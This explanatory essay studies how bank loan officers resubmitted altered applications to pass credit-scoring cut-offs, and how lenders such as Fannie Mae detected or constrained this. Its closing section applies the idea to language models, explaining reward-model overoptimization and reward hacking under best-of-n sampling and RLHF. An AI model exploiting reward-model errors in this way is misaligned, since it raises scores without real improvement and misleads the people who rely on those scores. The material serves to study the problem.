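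### Five attempts in thirteen minutes

Berg and colleagues give the full history of one loan. On May 4, 2009, when the cut-off was 11, a customer applied to borrow €4,000. The officer made five attempts:

| Time | Liabilities | Monthly income | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03:24 pm | €23,000 | €1,900 | 12 | Automatic rejection |
| 4:14:28 pm | €23,000 | €1,950 | 12 | Automatic rejection |
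| 4:15:00 pm | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | Passed, but the officer rejected it |
| 4:15:31 pm | €19,000 | €1,950 | 12 | Automatic rejection |
| 4:16:23 pm | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | Accepted |

The application still failed with an extra €50 of income, but it passed after the officer removed €13,000 of debt. She then seems to have had second thoughts, because she withdrew it and raised the debt to €19,000. When that failed, she returned the debt to €10,000 and booked the loan.

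Berg and colleagues say the final figure was clearly not a correction, and that seems right. If €10,000 was right, the officer had no reason to replace it with €19,000, and if €19,000 was right, she had no honest reason to abandon it 52 seconds after it failed. She may have been unsure which debts to count, but in that case she changed her mind twice in 83 seconds and settled on the figure that earned her a fee.

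The sequence is also a rough search for the threshold. By the end, the officer knew that the largest debt that would pass was between €10,000 and €19,000. She did not narrow the range further and had little reason to, since she would earn the fee with any passing figure. The official systems kept only the last row.

The researchers chose this loan because it was striking. To find out whether officers regularly did this, they studied a change in the bank's rules.

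### What happened when the cut-off moved

Until the end of 2008, a rating of 14 or lower passed. On January 1, 2009, the bank tightened the cut-off to 11 because it was worried about the European economy, so a customer with a rating of 12 no longer passed. The bank did not change the rating formula, the bonus scheme or the officers' performance targets.

The average number of attempts changed as follows:

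| First rating | Attempts before January 2009 | Attempts from January 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 13 | 2.04 | 2.68 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |
| 16 | 2.96 | 2.64 |

Under the old rule, the average number of scoring attempts jumped from 2.09 at a rating of 14, which passed, to 3.23 at 15, which failed. Under the new rule, the jump moved to the new cutoff, where the average rose from 1.93 at a rating of 11 to 2.76 at 12.

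The recession is unlikely to explain this, because officers did not become more persistent with everyone. They made hardly any more attempts for customers with ratings of 10 or better. They made fewer for customers with ratings of 15 or worse, presumably because these customers were now too far from passing for a few changed figures to be enough.

The result also holds after adjusting for loan size, customer characteristics and the individual officer's habits. A failing first rating was associated with roughly 30 percent more attempts. Officers made more attempts for larger loans, which paid higher fees, and slightly fewer for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on the bank's own account records and less on what the officer typed.

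Officers might also have adjusted the figures before their first attempt, which would make even the first rating unreliable. Berg and colleagues looked for a cluster of first ratings on the passing side of the cut-off and found none, though the margins of error were wide enough to hide a moderate one.

The working paper's tables imply that about 35,400 applications failed on the first attempt, and that only about 5,600 of these (16 percent) had passed by the last. Those 5,600 were a little over 2 percent of all applications. The financial score rose on average by 0.19 for applications that had failed at first and by 0.03 for those that had passed, while the other four scores barely changed. A rise of 0.19 lowers the estimated odds of default by about 17 percent.

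### Correction or manipulation

The jump in attempts could have happened without any cheating. An honest officer may recheck a rejected file and sometimes find that she entered a debt twice. The jump would still move with the cut-off, because the rejections moved with it. Berg and colleagues call this the information correction hypothesis. The alternative, the information manipulation hypothesis, is that officers changed figures to earn fees.

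The two hypotheses imply different default rates. If the changes were corrections, the final figures are accurate, and a loan with a final rating of 11 carries the same risk whether the officer needed one attempt or six. If the changes were manipulation, some of those loans are really 12s or 13s and should default more often. The extra defaults should also appear mainly at the cut-off, where officers gain the most from a false figure.

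The researchers split the loans into those with one or two attempts and those with more than two, and counted defaults in the first 12 months:

| Final rating | Before 2009: one or two attempts | Before 2009: more than two | From 2009: one or two attempts | From 2009: more than two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.96% | 2.51% | 2.77% | 2.60% |
| 10 | 2.73% | 2.37% | 3.91% | 4.31% |
| 11 | 4.75% | 5.83% | 7.83% | 10.11% |
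| 12 | 5.20% | 5.69% | no loans | no loans |
| 13 | 7.76% | 6.35% | no loans | no loans |
| 14 | 7.09% | 12.15% | no loans | no loans |

Among loans at the old cut-off of 14, the default rate was 12.15 percent for those with more than two attempts and 7.09 percent for the others. At the new cut-off of 11, the rates were 10.11 and 7.83 percent. Both differences are much too large to be due to chance. Before the cut-off changed, when 11 was still a comfortable pass, the difference at 11 was about one percentage point, which could easily have been due to chance.

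The study makes 23 other such comparisons, one for each remaining rating in each period. None is significant at the usual 5 percent level. Three are significant at the weaker 10 percent level, about as many as chance would produce, and in two of those three the loans with more attempts defaulted less.

The true gap at the cut-off may be larger than the table shows. If an officer deleted a debt and passed on her second attempt, that loan is in the "one or two" group, so the comparison group probably contains some manipulated loans.

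### How well the number of attempts predicts default

Across all the loans, those with more attempts defaulted more often, even after the researchers controlled for the final rating, the loan size, the customer's characteristics and the individual officer. An increase of one standard deviation, from one attempt to 2.63, adds 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points to the default rate, a relative increase of 12 to 16 percent over the average of 2.49 percent. Without these controls the association is about three times as strong, partly because loans with many attempts tended to have worse ratings to begin with.

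The association also appears among loans that the same officer handled. This matters because some officers may be careless, and a careless officer would make more typing errors, need more attempts and perhaps choose worse customers.

A high number of attempts is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a particular loan is bad. Even at the old cut-off, nearly 88 percent of the loans with more than two attempts did not default in their first year. A low number is not very reassuring either. For a given number of attempts, loans defaulted more often if the officer had used the scoring system heavily in the previous three months. Berg and colleagues suspect that experienced officers had learned which changes worked and so needed fewer tries.

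### The first rating was the better guide

The researchers also tested whether the improvement between the first and last rating contained any real information. One can write the idea as

default risk = a + b × (first rating) + c × (last rating − first rating)

Suppose a customer's rating starts at 13 and ends at 11. If the officer corrected genuine mistakes, the customer should default about as often as others rated 11. The change in rating then matters as much as the first rating, so c equals b. If the officer made up the new figures, the customer should default like someone rated 13, and c is zero.

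Berg and colleagues found that the first rating predicted default and the later change in rating did not. This is probably their most direct evidence against honest correction, because real corrections should have made the ratings more accurate. However, they report the result in one sentence, without the estimates. Most applications had only one attempt, so there was no change to study, and an imprecise estimate of c could look like zero even if some of the changes were genuine.

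The time between attempts was another clue, because trying another number takes seconds, much less than checking a pay slip or calling the customer. Among loans with more than one attempt, those with shorter gaps defaulted more. The estimate implies that loans with an average gap of one minute had a default rate about 0.3 percentage points higher than similar loans with an average gap of one hour.

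Loans on which officers had reduced the recorded liabilities or costs defaulted more often than other loans with the same final rating. A 10 percent cut in recorded costs was associated with a default rate about 0.24 percentage points higher. Increases in income or assets had no clear effect. Officers needed a document to support added income or assets, but they could reduce a customer's debts or living costs by leaving something out. The Pennsylvania loan in the Quicken complaint was allegedly misleading in the same way, because it left out a mortgage payment.

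### Could the borrowers have been riskier anyway?

Alternatively, the officers may have changed the figures honestly but made more attempts for customers who were riskier in ways the score missed. The number of attempts would then still predict default.

Complicated finances are not a good explanation for the pattern. An officer may make and correct more mistakes when scoring someone with two part-time jobs and several store cards, and that person may also be a worse risk than the rating suggests. But such customers exist at every rating, and away from the cut-off, loans with many attempts did not default noticeably more often.

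Customers' desperation is a better explanation. After a rejection, customers with good prospects elsewhere may leave for another bank, while those with no other options ask the officer to try again. Only rejected customers would sort themselves this way, so the extra defaults would appear at the cut-off and move with it, as they did. But the timing of the attempts is evidence against this explanation. Customers who tried other banks before coming back would leave a gap of days between attempts, yet loans with short gaps defaulted more often. Some customers may still have pleaded with the officer on the spot, so desperation could account for part of the difference.

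Officers may also have corrected the figures honestly but selectively. Suppose typing errors are as likely to help a customer as to hurt one, and after a rejection the officer looks only for errors that hurt, fixing them until the application passes. Every change she makes is accurate, as the payday balance was in the Minnesota loan, but the final ratings are too favorable on average. This would also produce extra defaults at the cut-off. It fits less well with the finding about the first rating, because fixing a real error should still make the later rating more informative.

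Paying officers by volume can raise defaults even if nobody changes a figure. In *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a controlled experiment in which a bank paid some of its loan officers based on how much they lent. Those officers made 31 percent more loans, and the default rate rose by 24 percent, although the approved borrowers looked no different in the bank's data. Agarwal and Ben-David concluded that the officers had overlooked unfavorable soft information, meaning impressions and context that don't fit into a data field.

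Something similar could have happened at the European bank. An officer there could not use soft information to approve a customer who had failed, but she could refuse one who had passed. About 17 percent of applications passed on the last attempt and still received no offer. An officer paid by volume might have had a bad feeling about a customer and resubmitted the application anyway.

Manipulation is still the most likely explanation for at least part of the extra default. It explains the pattern at the cut-off, the uninformative improvements, the quick retries and the shrinking debts, and none of the alternatives easily explains all four. It also overlaps with hidden risk, since a debt that the officer deleted is a risk the score missed. It is much less certain how much of the 5-point gap at the old cut-off came from false figures. Measuring that would require comparing the entered figures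 with the customers' documents for a large number of loans, and Berg and colleagues did not have such an audit.

### What changed in the published version

The journal version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), keeps the main conclusion that officers paid by volume manipulate ratings even when the ratings use only hard information (facts that are in principle objective and checkable), but it frames this conclusion differently. The working paper was a reply to people who thought that lending would improve after the financial crisis if banks replaced officers' judgment with scores. The published version groups the officers' behavior with scandals such as the rigging of the LIBOR interest rate, in which employees well below senior management manipulated supposedly objective numbers.

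The two versions also describe the officers differently. In the 2013 version, officers with a poor recent success rate made more attempts per application, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers compared each officer only with their own record at other times. The 2020 version reports that manipulation was widespread among officers and that low performers manipulated more toward the end of the year, which makes sense because the bonus depended on each year's lending.

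Unlike the working paper, the published version estimates the cost to the bank, a fall of 1.5 percentage points in return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' capital). This is a large loss for shareholders, but it does not require a large share of bad loans, because banks fund most of their lending with borrowed money. For example, if a bank had €8 of equity for every €100 of loans, a 1.5-point fall would equal 12 cents a year per €100 lent.

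### From consumer loans to mortgages

The European study is good evidence that staff with sales targets will change figures to get past a cut-off, even when a computer makes the decision. There is little reason to think mortgage staff with similar incentives would behave better, but the study is a weaker guide to how large the effect would be among them.

The European officers had no human underwriter to fall back on, so they had more to gain from a pass on any one loan than mortgage officers did. But mortgages are much larger, which may strengthen the incentive to resubmit. The European officers made about 12 percent more attempts for a loan of €20,700 than for one of €10,000, though this trend may not hold for loans ten times the size.

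Mortgage applications also contain different figures for staff to change. The consumer ratings did not depend on the value of a house, so the study has no bearing on inflated appraisals. A mortgage default can cost the lender much less than the full balance if the house is worth enough, so the consumer default rates are a poor guide to mortgage losses.

Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, studied 76,372 mortgage applications at a major European bank, where riskier loans needed approval from a risk manager as well as the loan officer. His data included the officers' first entries as well as their final ones. This mattered because officers who expected a refusal could change the figures to keep a risky loan away from the risk manager. Such changes would raise the default rate among unreviewed loans and make the review look more effective than it was.

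Berg corrected for this by sorting the applications according to the first figures entered. The estimated reduction in the default rate from review then fell from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points. He considers this change consistent with manipulation by loan officers, but it is small, so manipulation probably explained only a little of the difference between reviewed and unreviewed loans at that bank.

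*Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance* (Garmaise, 2015) found larger differences among American mortgage borrowers. Significantly more of them reported assets just above a round number than just below it, and those just above were almost 25 percentage points more likely to become delinquent, in a sample where the average delinquency rate was 20 percent. When nobody had verified the assets, the difference was more than 40 points. Garmaise attributes the pattern to misreporting by borrowers, and it concerns round numbers in general, so it does not show how often loan officers resubmitted applications. It does suggest that in mortgages, too, false figures near a threshold can indicate a much higher risk of delinquency.

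The number of attempts would be harder to interpret in America, because lenders must often resubmit a loan when the borrower's figures turn out to be worse than those first submitted. Fannie Mae currently requires resubmission if the verified debt-to-income ratio is 40 percent instead of 35, or 46 instead of 44, though not if it is 48 instead of 46. Lenders must also resubmit if the borrower's documented reserves fall below 90 percent of the amount the software required them to verify. To use the count as a warning sign, an American lender would have to exclude these required submissions and look for figures that improve soon after a refer.

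## How lenders responded and what it cost honest borrowers

The European bank's risk managers rarely read its archive of attempts, so the archive was of little use. In the United States, Fannie Mae warned lenders when they resubmitted a loan unusually often, and designed software to compare one submission with the next. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also rewarded lenders for taking income and asset figures from payroll and bank records. Some European banks had a second employee check the first employee's work. For more than seven years, Fannie Mae also made approval harder for applicants with high debts, partly because it could not trust the figures. All of these measures affect honest applicants too, and the harm from the last one is the best documented.

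### Warnings and caps

Fannie Mae's *Mortgage Fraud Prevention* page lists an excessive number of AUS submissions among many red flags, along with correction fluid on documents and employers whose only address is a post office box. Fannie Mae adds that a red flag does not necessarily mean anyone intended fraud.

Desktop Underwriter can also give this warning itself. Fannie Mae's *DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022), a section of its guide for lenders, describes a message that appears when an unusually high number of resubmissions may be the result of data manipulation. The *DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2019) already included the same message. The message does not change the recommendation, so a loan officer who finds a passing income on the thirtieth try still gets her approval, and her employer may or may not act on the warning.

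The warning therefore places very little burden on an honest borrower, but it is weak protection because it relies on the lender to investigate a loan that the lender wants to sell. Fannie Mae does not state how many resubmissions trigger the warning. This makes it harder for a lender's staff to stay just below the limit, although they could learn the number by noticing when the warning appears.

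Fannie Mae may since have dropped the message. Its *Desktop Underwriter Potential Red Flag Messages* (2026), a table dated November 13, lists five messages, and none concerns the number of submissions. One appears when a lender first describes the house as an investment and then, on a resubmission, as the borrower's main home. The lender must confirm that the first entry was a mistake or get a detailed explanation. Otherwise it must change the entry back and resubmit the loan.

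A cap on resubmissions would be stricter than a warning, but no agency appears to have one. Fannie Mae's guidance on the warning includes no maximum. George's finding of no limits also covered FHA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, but it is twelve years old.

A cap would also conflict with the agencies' own rules, which sometimes require resubmission. If a lender submits a $100,000 loan on a $120,000 house, Fannie Mae lets the loan grow to $100,500 without a resubmission. If the loan starts at $108,000, exactly 90 percent of the house's value, any increase requires one, because a loan above 90 percent calls for different mortgage insurance. Freddie Mac's *Reminders for Resubmissions after the Note Date* (2021) describes cases in which lenders must resubmit because the data turned out to be wrong, even after the borrower has signed. Under a cap, a lender that had used up its attempts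 would have to leave a known error in the file or give up the loan.

### Comparing one submission with the next

The changes between submissions are more informative than the number of submissions. In 2013, Fannie Mae applied for a patent on analyzing these changes. *Automated Detection of Underwriting System Manipulation* (Monaco, Gibbs and colleagues, 2014) describes software that compares fields such as income, debts, assets and occupancy across successive submissions and checks whether the changes turned a rejection into an approval.

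To check income, the software gathers all submissions for the same borrowers and property within 90 days of each other. It then compares the lowest income anyone entered with the income in the last submission. An increase counts as suspicious if it came with a better recommendation or brought the debt-to-income ratio below 45 percent. The larger the increase, the more often Fannie Mae's reviewers had found that the income was misrepresented. Because the software matches on borrower and property, a loan officer cannot avoid this check just by opening a new file.

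This approach can also clear a file that a simple count of submissions would flag. Monaco and colleagues describe a loan submitted five times, in September and April, with three different incomes in April. The loan amount did not change with the income, so they considered misrepresentation unlikely.

The income comparison was one of many clues in a larger statistical model, which also considered the size of the employer and the borrower's income on any earlier mortgage. The patent application includes results for about 58,000 loans that Fannie Mae had bought and then selected at random for review. Grouped by the model's predicted risk, they come out as follows:

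| Predicted chance of misrepresented income | Loans reviewed | Loans with misrepresented income | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 17,366 | 97 | 0.6% |
| 1% to below 3% | 27,404 | 188 | 0.7% |
| 3% to below 5% | 9,598 | 94 | 1.0% |
| 5% or more | 4,007 | 75 | 1.9% |

Loans in the model's highest-risk group were about two and a half times as likely as the average loan to involve misrepresented income. But if Fannie Mae had refused every loan in that group, it would have turned away about 52 acceptable loans for each bad one and still missed five-sixths of the bad ones.

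Fannie Mae instead designed the software to choose loans for human review months after buying them. This is a much better use, since a mistaken flag takes some of a reviewer's time without harming the borrower. But the table does not show how much the income comparison contributed, and a patent application does not establish that Fannie Mae used the method routinely.

The proposed system could also test whether an error mattered by checking whether the borrower would have qualified with the correct figures. Similarly, under Fannie Mae's rules, a lender that discovers wrong data in a loan may need to have the corrected figures run through Desktop Underwriter to confirm that the loan would still pass and that the lender can keep Fannie Mae's waiver of some of its liability.

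### Taking the figures from the source

Source verification takes away some of the control over the figures that warnings leave with the submitter. With the borrower's permission, a data company reports what an employer's payroll system, a bank or the tax authority has on record, and the underwriting software compares the report with the application. A loan officer may still discover that an income of $4,270 would pass, but this doesn't help her if payroll records show $3,600.

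Fannie Mae introduced this kind of check in 2016 as part of its Day 1 Certainty program. When Desktop Underwriter validates a borrower's income, assets or employment, Fannie Mae gives up much of its right to hold the lender responsible for errors in the validated item, which reduces the lender's risk of having to buy back the loan. Training slides from the mortgage insurer Enact show that by 2018 the software had messages for cases in which it could not validate employment. In the 2019 edition of the slides, the findings report has a separate section for Day 1 Certainty messages.

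The basic bargain remains in place. In 2026 Fannie Mae's guide for lenders still has sections on the validation service and on relief from enforcement. According to *General information for using Loan Product Advisor*, a section of Freddie Mac's guide, Freddie Mac's system, now called Loan Product Advisor, also reports whether a loan is eligible for purchase and whether the lender qualifies for relief from some of its promises about the loan.

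In principle this is the most direct remedy for threshold search on income and assets, because it makes false entries useless without limiting honest ones. It would do less about other kinds of manipulation. Payroll records do not list a borrower's debts, and leaving out debts was the change most clearly linked to default at the European bank. In the Minnesota loan, a bank record would have confirmed the payday balance, and the software could have caught the manipulation only by checking balances on other days too.

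Verification also works better for some honest borrowers than for others. An employee of a large company may have a complete payroll record, while someone who works for several households may have nothing that a data company can report. The lender can still accept paper documents from her, but it keeps more of the risk, so it has a reason to prefer the company employee.

Source records could also correct for income that applicants leave out. *An Overview of Enterprise Debt-to-Income Ratios* (2019), from the Office of Inspector General of the FHFA, which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, explains that borrowers often document only as much income as they need for approval. A nurse with a weekend job may leave it out if her main salary is enough. Her recorded debt-to-income ratio is then too high, and when she repays without trouble, high ratios look safer than they are. The approval cut-off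 therefore distorts the data even when every applicant is honest.

### A second reviewer

Lenders can also have a second person check the case before approving a loan. At the European mortgage lender Berg studied, software sorted applications by credit rating and loan-to-value ratio. Loan officers could approve the "green" ones, about 89 percent, on their own. Nearly all the rest were "yellow" and needed approval from a risk manager, who read the documents but never spoke to the borrower.

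The officer's pay depended on lending volume, while the risk manager had a fixed salary and took the blame if too many loans defaulted. In one case, a couple wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed renovation, but nobody had included the cost. The officer had reason to overlook the omission, but the risk manager rejected the application.

In May 2009 the bank extended review to more applications, including those with ratings of 6 to 8 and loans worth 90 to 100 percent of the property. Berg compared default rates for these loans before and after the change, using unaffected loans as a control group, and found that the odds of default within two years fell by almost 60 percent. He also compared loans just on either side of the new cut-off. Loans with a rating of 5, which needed no review, had a default rate of 4.36 percent, and he estimated that review would have cut this by 2.8 percentage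 points.

Review also reduced lending. About 43 percent of green applications ended in a loan, compared with 28 percent of yellow ones. Some of that difference may come from applicants who chose another bank, but risk managers also rejected about one application in five.

It is possible to estimate how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid. Let p be the default rate if the bank had approved everyone, a the share that the risk managers approve, and r the default rate among those they reject. If review halves the default rate of approved loans, then

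a × (p/2) + (1 − a) × r = p

Berg takes p to be about 5 percent near the cut-off. He gives r as 15 percent, which follows if the risk managers approve 80 percent. But his formula uses an approval rate of two-thirds, which makes r 10 percent. Either way, 85 to 90 percent of the rejected applicants would not have defaulted in the first two years.

The bank may still have been right to reject them. It earned a margin of about 1 percent a year on these loans and expected to recover about 69 percent of the balance after a default. With a two-year default rate of 10 percent, or roughly 5 percent a year, expected losses are about 1.6 percent a year, more than the margin. Rejecting the whole group therefore saves the bank money, even though most people in it would have paid. Honest borrowers would be rejected this way even without any manipulation, because the risk managers cannot tell which applicants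 will default.

A second reviewer is less useful if the first employee can anticipate what the reviewer will check. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) studied 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. A loan officer answered seven questions on topics such as the quality of a firm's management, and software combined the answers with financial data to produce a rating from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). The loan officer could override that rating. For 77 percent of the ratings, a credit officer then had to approve the result.

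Officers proposed higher ratings when they knew somebody would review the ratings. The difference averaged 0.2 of a notch, equivalent to raising one rating in five by a full notch. Reviewers reversed only about one in eight of the inflated ratings.

They reversed about one in six open overrides but seldom corrected a generous answer to a question about management. Officers seem to have learned this, since those with less experience of the system inflated ratings mainly through overrides, while experienced officers relied more on the questions.

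The Swiss loan officers apparently raised ratings mostly for clients who deserved it. At the two banks where Brown and colleagues could match ratings to later defaults, clients whose ratings had been raised were less likely to default than their financial data alone suggested, even when the rating was subject to review. A reviewer who marked down every raised rating would therefore have hurt some good businesses. The reviewers' actual corrections did not predict default, but the sample had only 161 defaults and could easily have missed a modest benefit from them.

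The risk managers in Berg's study probably did better because they could refuse a loan outright and because a mortgage file contains more evidence that a remote reviewer can check, such as an appraisal or an income statement. Small-business lending depends more on the officer's knowledge of the client. Berg's results are therefore the better guide to cases like the mortgage resubmissions, where the disputed figures come from documents.

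### A stricter rule for everyone with high debts

Fannie Mae could also protect itself by making its software stricter about the figures the company trusted least. Before 2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought loans to borrowers whose debt payments took up as much as 65 percent of their income. In December 2009, Fannie Mae lowered the maximum to 50 percent. For borrowers between 45 and 50 percent, it added an overlay, an extra requirement on top of the software's normal risk assessment.

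Rahman (2024), in *Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality*, studied what happened when Fannie Mae removed this overlay in July 2017. The restrictions, which he calls undisclosed, were partly public. Fannie Mae's *2018 vs. 2008* describes a requirement for "strong compensating factors" above 45 percent. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Fannie Expects More Business from DTI Shift* gives two examples, a loan for less than 80 percent of the property's value or savings to cover at least 12 months of payments. Because the full formula was secret, a rejected applicant still could not have known exactly what she lacked.

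According to Rahman, Fannie Mae needed the overlay because data on income and debts had become unreliable before the financial crisis. Staff had miscalculated some incomes and overstated or invented others. Some files had no documents to support the income, and others left out a second mortgage. Threshold search was at most one cause of the unreliable data, and Rahman does not estimate its share, so the cost of the overlay is the cost of responding to bad data in general.

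A simple model explains why bad data are a problem for a scorecard. Suppose the recorded debt ratio equals the true ratio plus a random error. A statistical model trained on the recorded ratios will estimate a weaker link with default than really exists:

estimated effect = true effect × variance of true ratios / (variance of true ratios + variance of errors)

If the errors are random and vary as much as the true ratios do, the estimated effect is half the true one. In practice the errors were not random, since people tend to exaggerate income when they need to, and this could shrink the estimate further. The scorecard would then be too lenient toward high ratios. An overlay makes up for this, but it applies equally to people whose figures are correct.

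A borrower who honestly reported earning $5,000 a month and owing $2,350 a month had a debt ratio of 47 percent, so until July 2017 she might have needed a large down payment or a year of savings to get an approval. If her loan officer had entered an income of $5,250, the ratio would have been 44.8 percent and the overlay would not have applied. The rule was introduced because reported incomes were unreliable, but it gave staff a new reason to exaggerate them slightly. This is probably why Fannie Mae's patent application singled out debt ratios that drop below 45 percent.

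### What happened when Fannie Mae removed the rule

By 2017 the data had improved, which Rahman attributes to better lender procedures and new tools for verifying borrowers' information. That April, FHFA told both companies to stop treating ratios of up to 50 percent as a problem in themselves, and Fannie Mae updated Desktop Underwriter at the end of July.

Before the update, Desktop Underwriter turned down about half of the applications with ratios between 45 and 50 percent, compared with about 10 percent of those with lower ratios. Immediately afterwards, it turned down about 10 percent of both groups.

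A change in the software's answers may not change who gets a loan. As Rahman points out, lenders might already have found ways around a rejection, such as underwriting the loan by hand or resubmitting it with different terms until the ratio fell to 45 percent. If these alternatives had worked for everyone, the update would not have changed lenders' final decisions.

Rahman tested this by comparing counties. He knew what share of each county's loan applications went through Desktop Underwriter in 2016, and expected the update to matter more where that share was higher. In simplified form, his model is

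approval rate = β × (Desktop Underwriter share × after update) + county effects + state-by-year effects + controls

The county effects remove lasting differences between counties, and the state-by-year effects remove changes that affected a whole state in a given year. The coefficient β measures how much more approvals rose in a county that relied entirely on Desktop Underwriter than in one that did not use it. Approval rates had followed similar paths in both kinds of county before 2017, which makes the comparison more credible.

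His most conservative estimate of β is 5 percentage points. About 46 percent of loans went through Desktop Underwriter, so lenders' overall approval rate rose by about 2.3 points, from 72.6 percent. The increase is far below 40 points because most applicants had lower debt ratios and had never faced the overlay.

The overlay alone, however, does not explain an estimate this large. Only 7.6 percent of applications to Desktop Underwriter were in the affected range, so a 40-point rise in approvals among them would raise overall approvals by about 3 points, even in a county where lenders used no other system. Rahman suggests that some applicants with ratios above 50 percent got below the new limit after the update. They could have done this honestly, by borrowing less or paying off a car loan, but he did not have the data to check. If he is right, some of the adjustment of ratios moved from the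 old cut-off to the new one.

To see whether the new loans were riskier, Rahman checked which loans fell 90 days behind within two years. He looked at loans with debt ratios between 40 and 50 percent that Fannie Mae bought in the seven months before and after the update. After the update, loans with ratios above 45 percent did not become significantly more likely to fall behind, compared with those below. The same was true in the areas where unemployment rose fastest, although the economy as a whole was strong.

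This is good evidence against a large increase in risk, but not against a moderate one. The estimates are slightly positive, and Rahman calculates that, given their margin of error, the increase could be as large as 0.26 to 0.36 percentage points. Only 1.3 percent of conventional loans had become seriously delinquent before the update, so he cannot rule out a relative increase of a fifth or more.

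The FHFA Office of Inspector General notes that the update also included a new version of the software's risk assessment, so Rahman's results reflect both this change and the removal of the overlay. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac then bought more loans with several risk factors at once, such as a high debt ratio and a low credit score. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Fannie Mae Updates DU After Surge in High-DTI Loans* (2018) reports that the surge caused an uproar among some private mortgage insurers, and that Fannie Mae changed the software again in March 2018. The experience supports judging high ratios together with a borrower's other risks, but it does not show that lenders can safely ignore ratios.

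### Who had paid for the restriction

Fannie Mae estimated that the overlay alone made 3 to 4 percent of applications ineligible between late 2016 and mid-2017, according to the inspector general. Desktop Underwriter handled almost 5 million conventional applications in 2015, and at that volume the overlay would have blocked 150,000 to 200,000 a year, though some of those would not have become loans anyway. The Urban Institute, a research organization, expected the change to add up to 95,000 mortgages a year, as reported in Inside Mortgage Finance's *Fannie's New DTI to Result in Increased Mortgage Approvals* (2017).

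The Urban Institute expected a large share of these loans to go to Black and Latino families, who more often had debt ratios above 45 percent. Rahman's results are consistent with this, since approvals rose more in counties where more of the applicants were not white. He could not see individual applicants' race and debt ratio together, so he cannot tell whether minority applicants were just more likely to be in the affected range or also benefited more from the software's approval.

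Approvals also rose less in states with many loan officers per applicant, and more in counties where lenders took applications without human contact. Staff with time to help had probably already found other ways to approve some of the people the software turned down, and the overlay was hardest on applicants without that help.

An FHA loan was the natural alternative for someone whose conventional application had failed, but lawsuits over bad underwriting had made these loans harder to get in some places. From 2011 the government sued many lenders, including Quicken, over their FHA loans, and a number of them withdrew from the program. Among counties that relied on Desktop Underwriter, conventional lending grew most after the 2017 update where the sued lenders had once made a large share of FHA loans. Rahman takes this as a sign that the lenders' withdrawal had left creditworthy borrowers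 without a loan of either kind.

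## Reward models under optimization

In the mortgage cases, a person had to decide to resubmit an application, whereas developers of language models build resubmission into their software. One program writes many answers to the same request, another scores them, and the software keeps the highest-scoring ones. The scoring program is a reward model, which developers train to predict which answers people prefer. Its score is a proxy for an answer's quality, so choosing from more and more answers can keep raising the score after the answers have stopped improving.

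### From human choices to a score

Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. After collecting thousands of these comparisons, the developers train a second model to read a prompt and an answer and return a single number, R. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give the standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model:

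P(people prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

If answer 1 scores one point higher than answer 2, the formula gives a 73 percent chance that a person prefers it. A two-point lead gives an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so the scale has no natural zero or cut-off.

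The formula is a close relative of the logit model inside FHA's scorecard, but a reward model learns from opinions instead of loan outcomes.

Developers use the finished reward model in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system returns the highest-scoring one, leaving the language model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm scores the model's answers and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, then repeats this with the adjusted model, often for thousands of steps. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

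### Best-of-n as resubmission

Best-of-n sampling automates resubmission. A model generates n answers to the same request, the reward model (the gatekeeper here) scores each one, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. The answers are generated independently, so earlier scores don't guide later attempts as they do in a threshold search. Reinforcement learning uses the scores from each round to shape the answers in the next.

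Both methods can exploit a reward model's errors without any intent to do so. The Bank of America underwriter was trying to trick the software, whereas best-of-n only compares n scores, and it will pick an answer that scores higher than it deserves without anything in the process representing the mistake. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, but heavy optimization still made the answers worse.

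A simple example shows how much of the improvement is real. Suppose an answer's score equals its true quality plus an independent error. Both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The variances add up to 2, so the score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 16 answers gains

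1.77 × 1.41 ≈ 2.5 units of score

Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average each supplies half of the winner's lead. The chosen answer is therefore about 1.25 units better than a typical one, and its score overstates the improvement by the same amount. More generally, as Gao and colleagues show, the share of the gain that is real is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

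*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

### Measuring how far the search has gone

To compare light and heavy optimization, researchers measure how far the answers have moved from what the original model would have written. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If Q(x) is the original probability of answer x and P(x) is its probability after optimization, then

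KL = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

This is the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, averaged over the answers that the optimized system gives. It is zero if nothing has changed. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

For best-of-n the formula has a simple solution. Rank all possible answers by score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Picking the best of n makes an answer at rank u exactly n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the chosen answers gives

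KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

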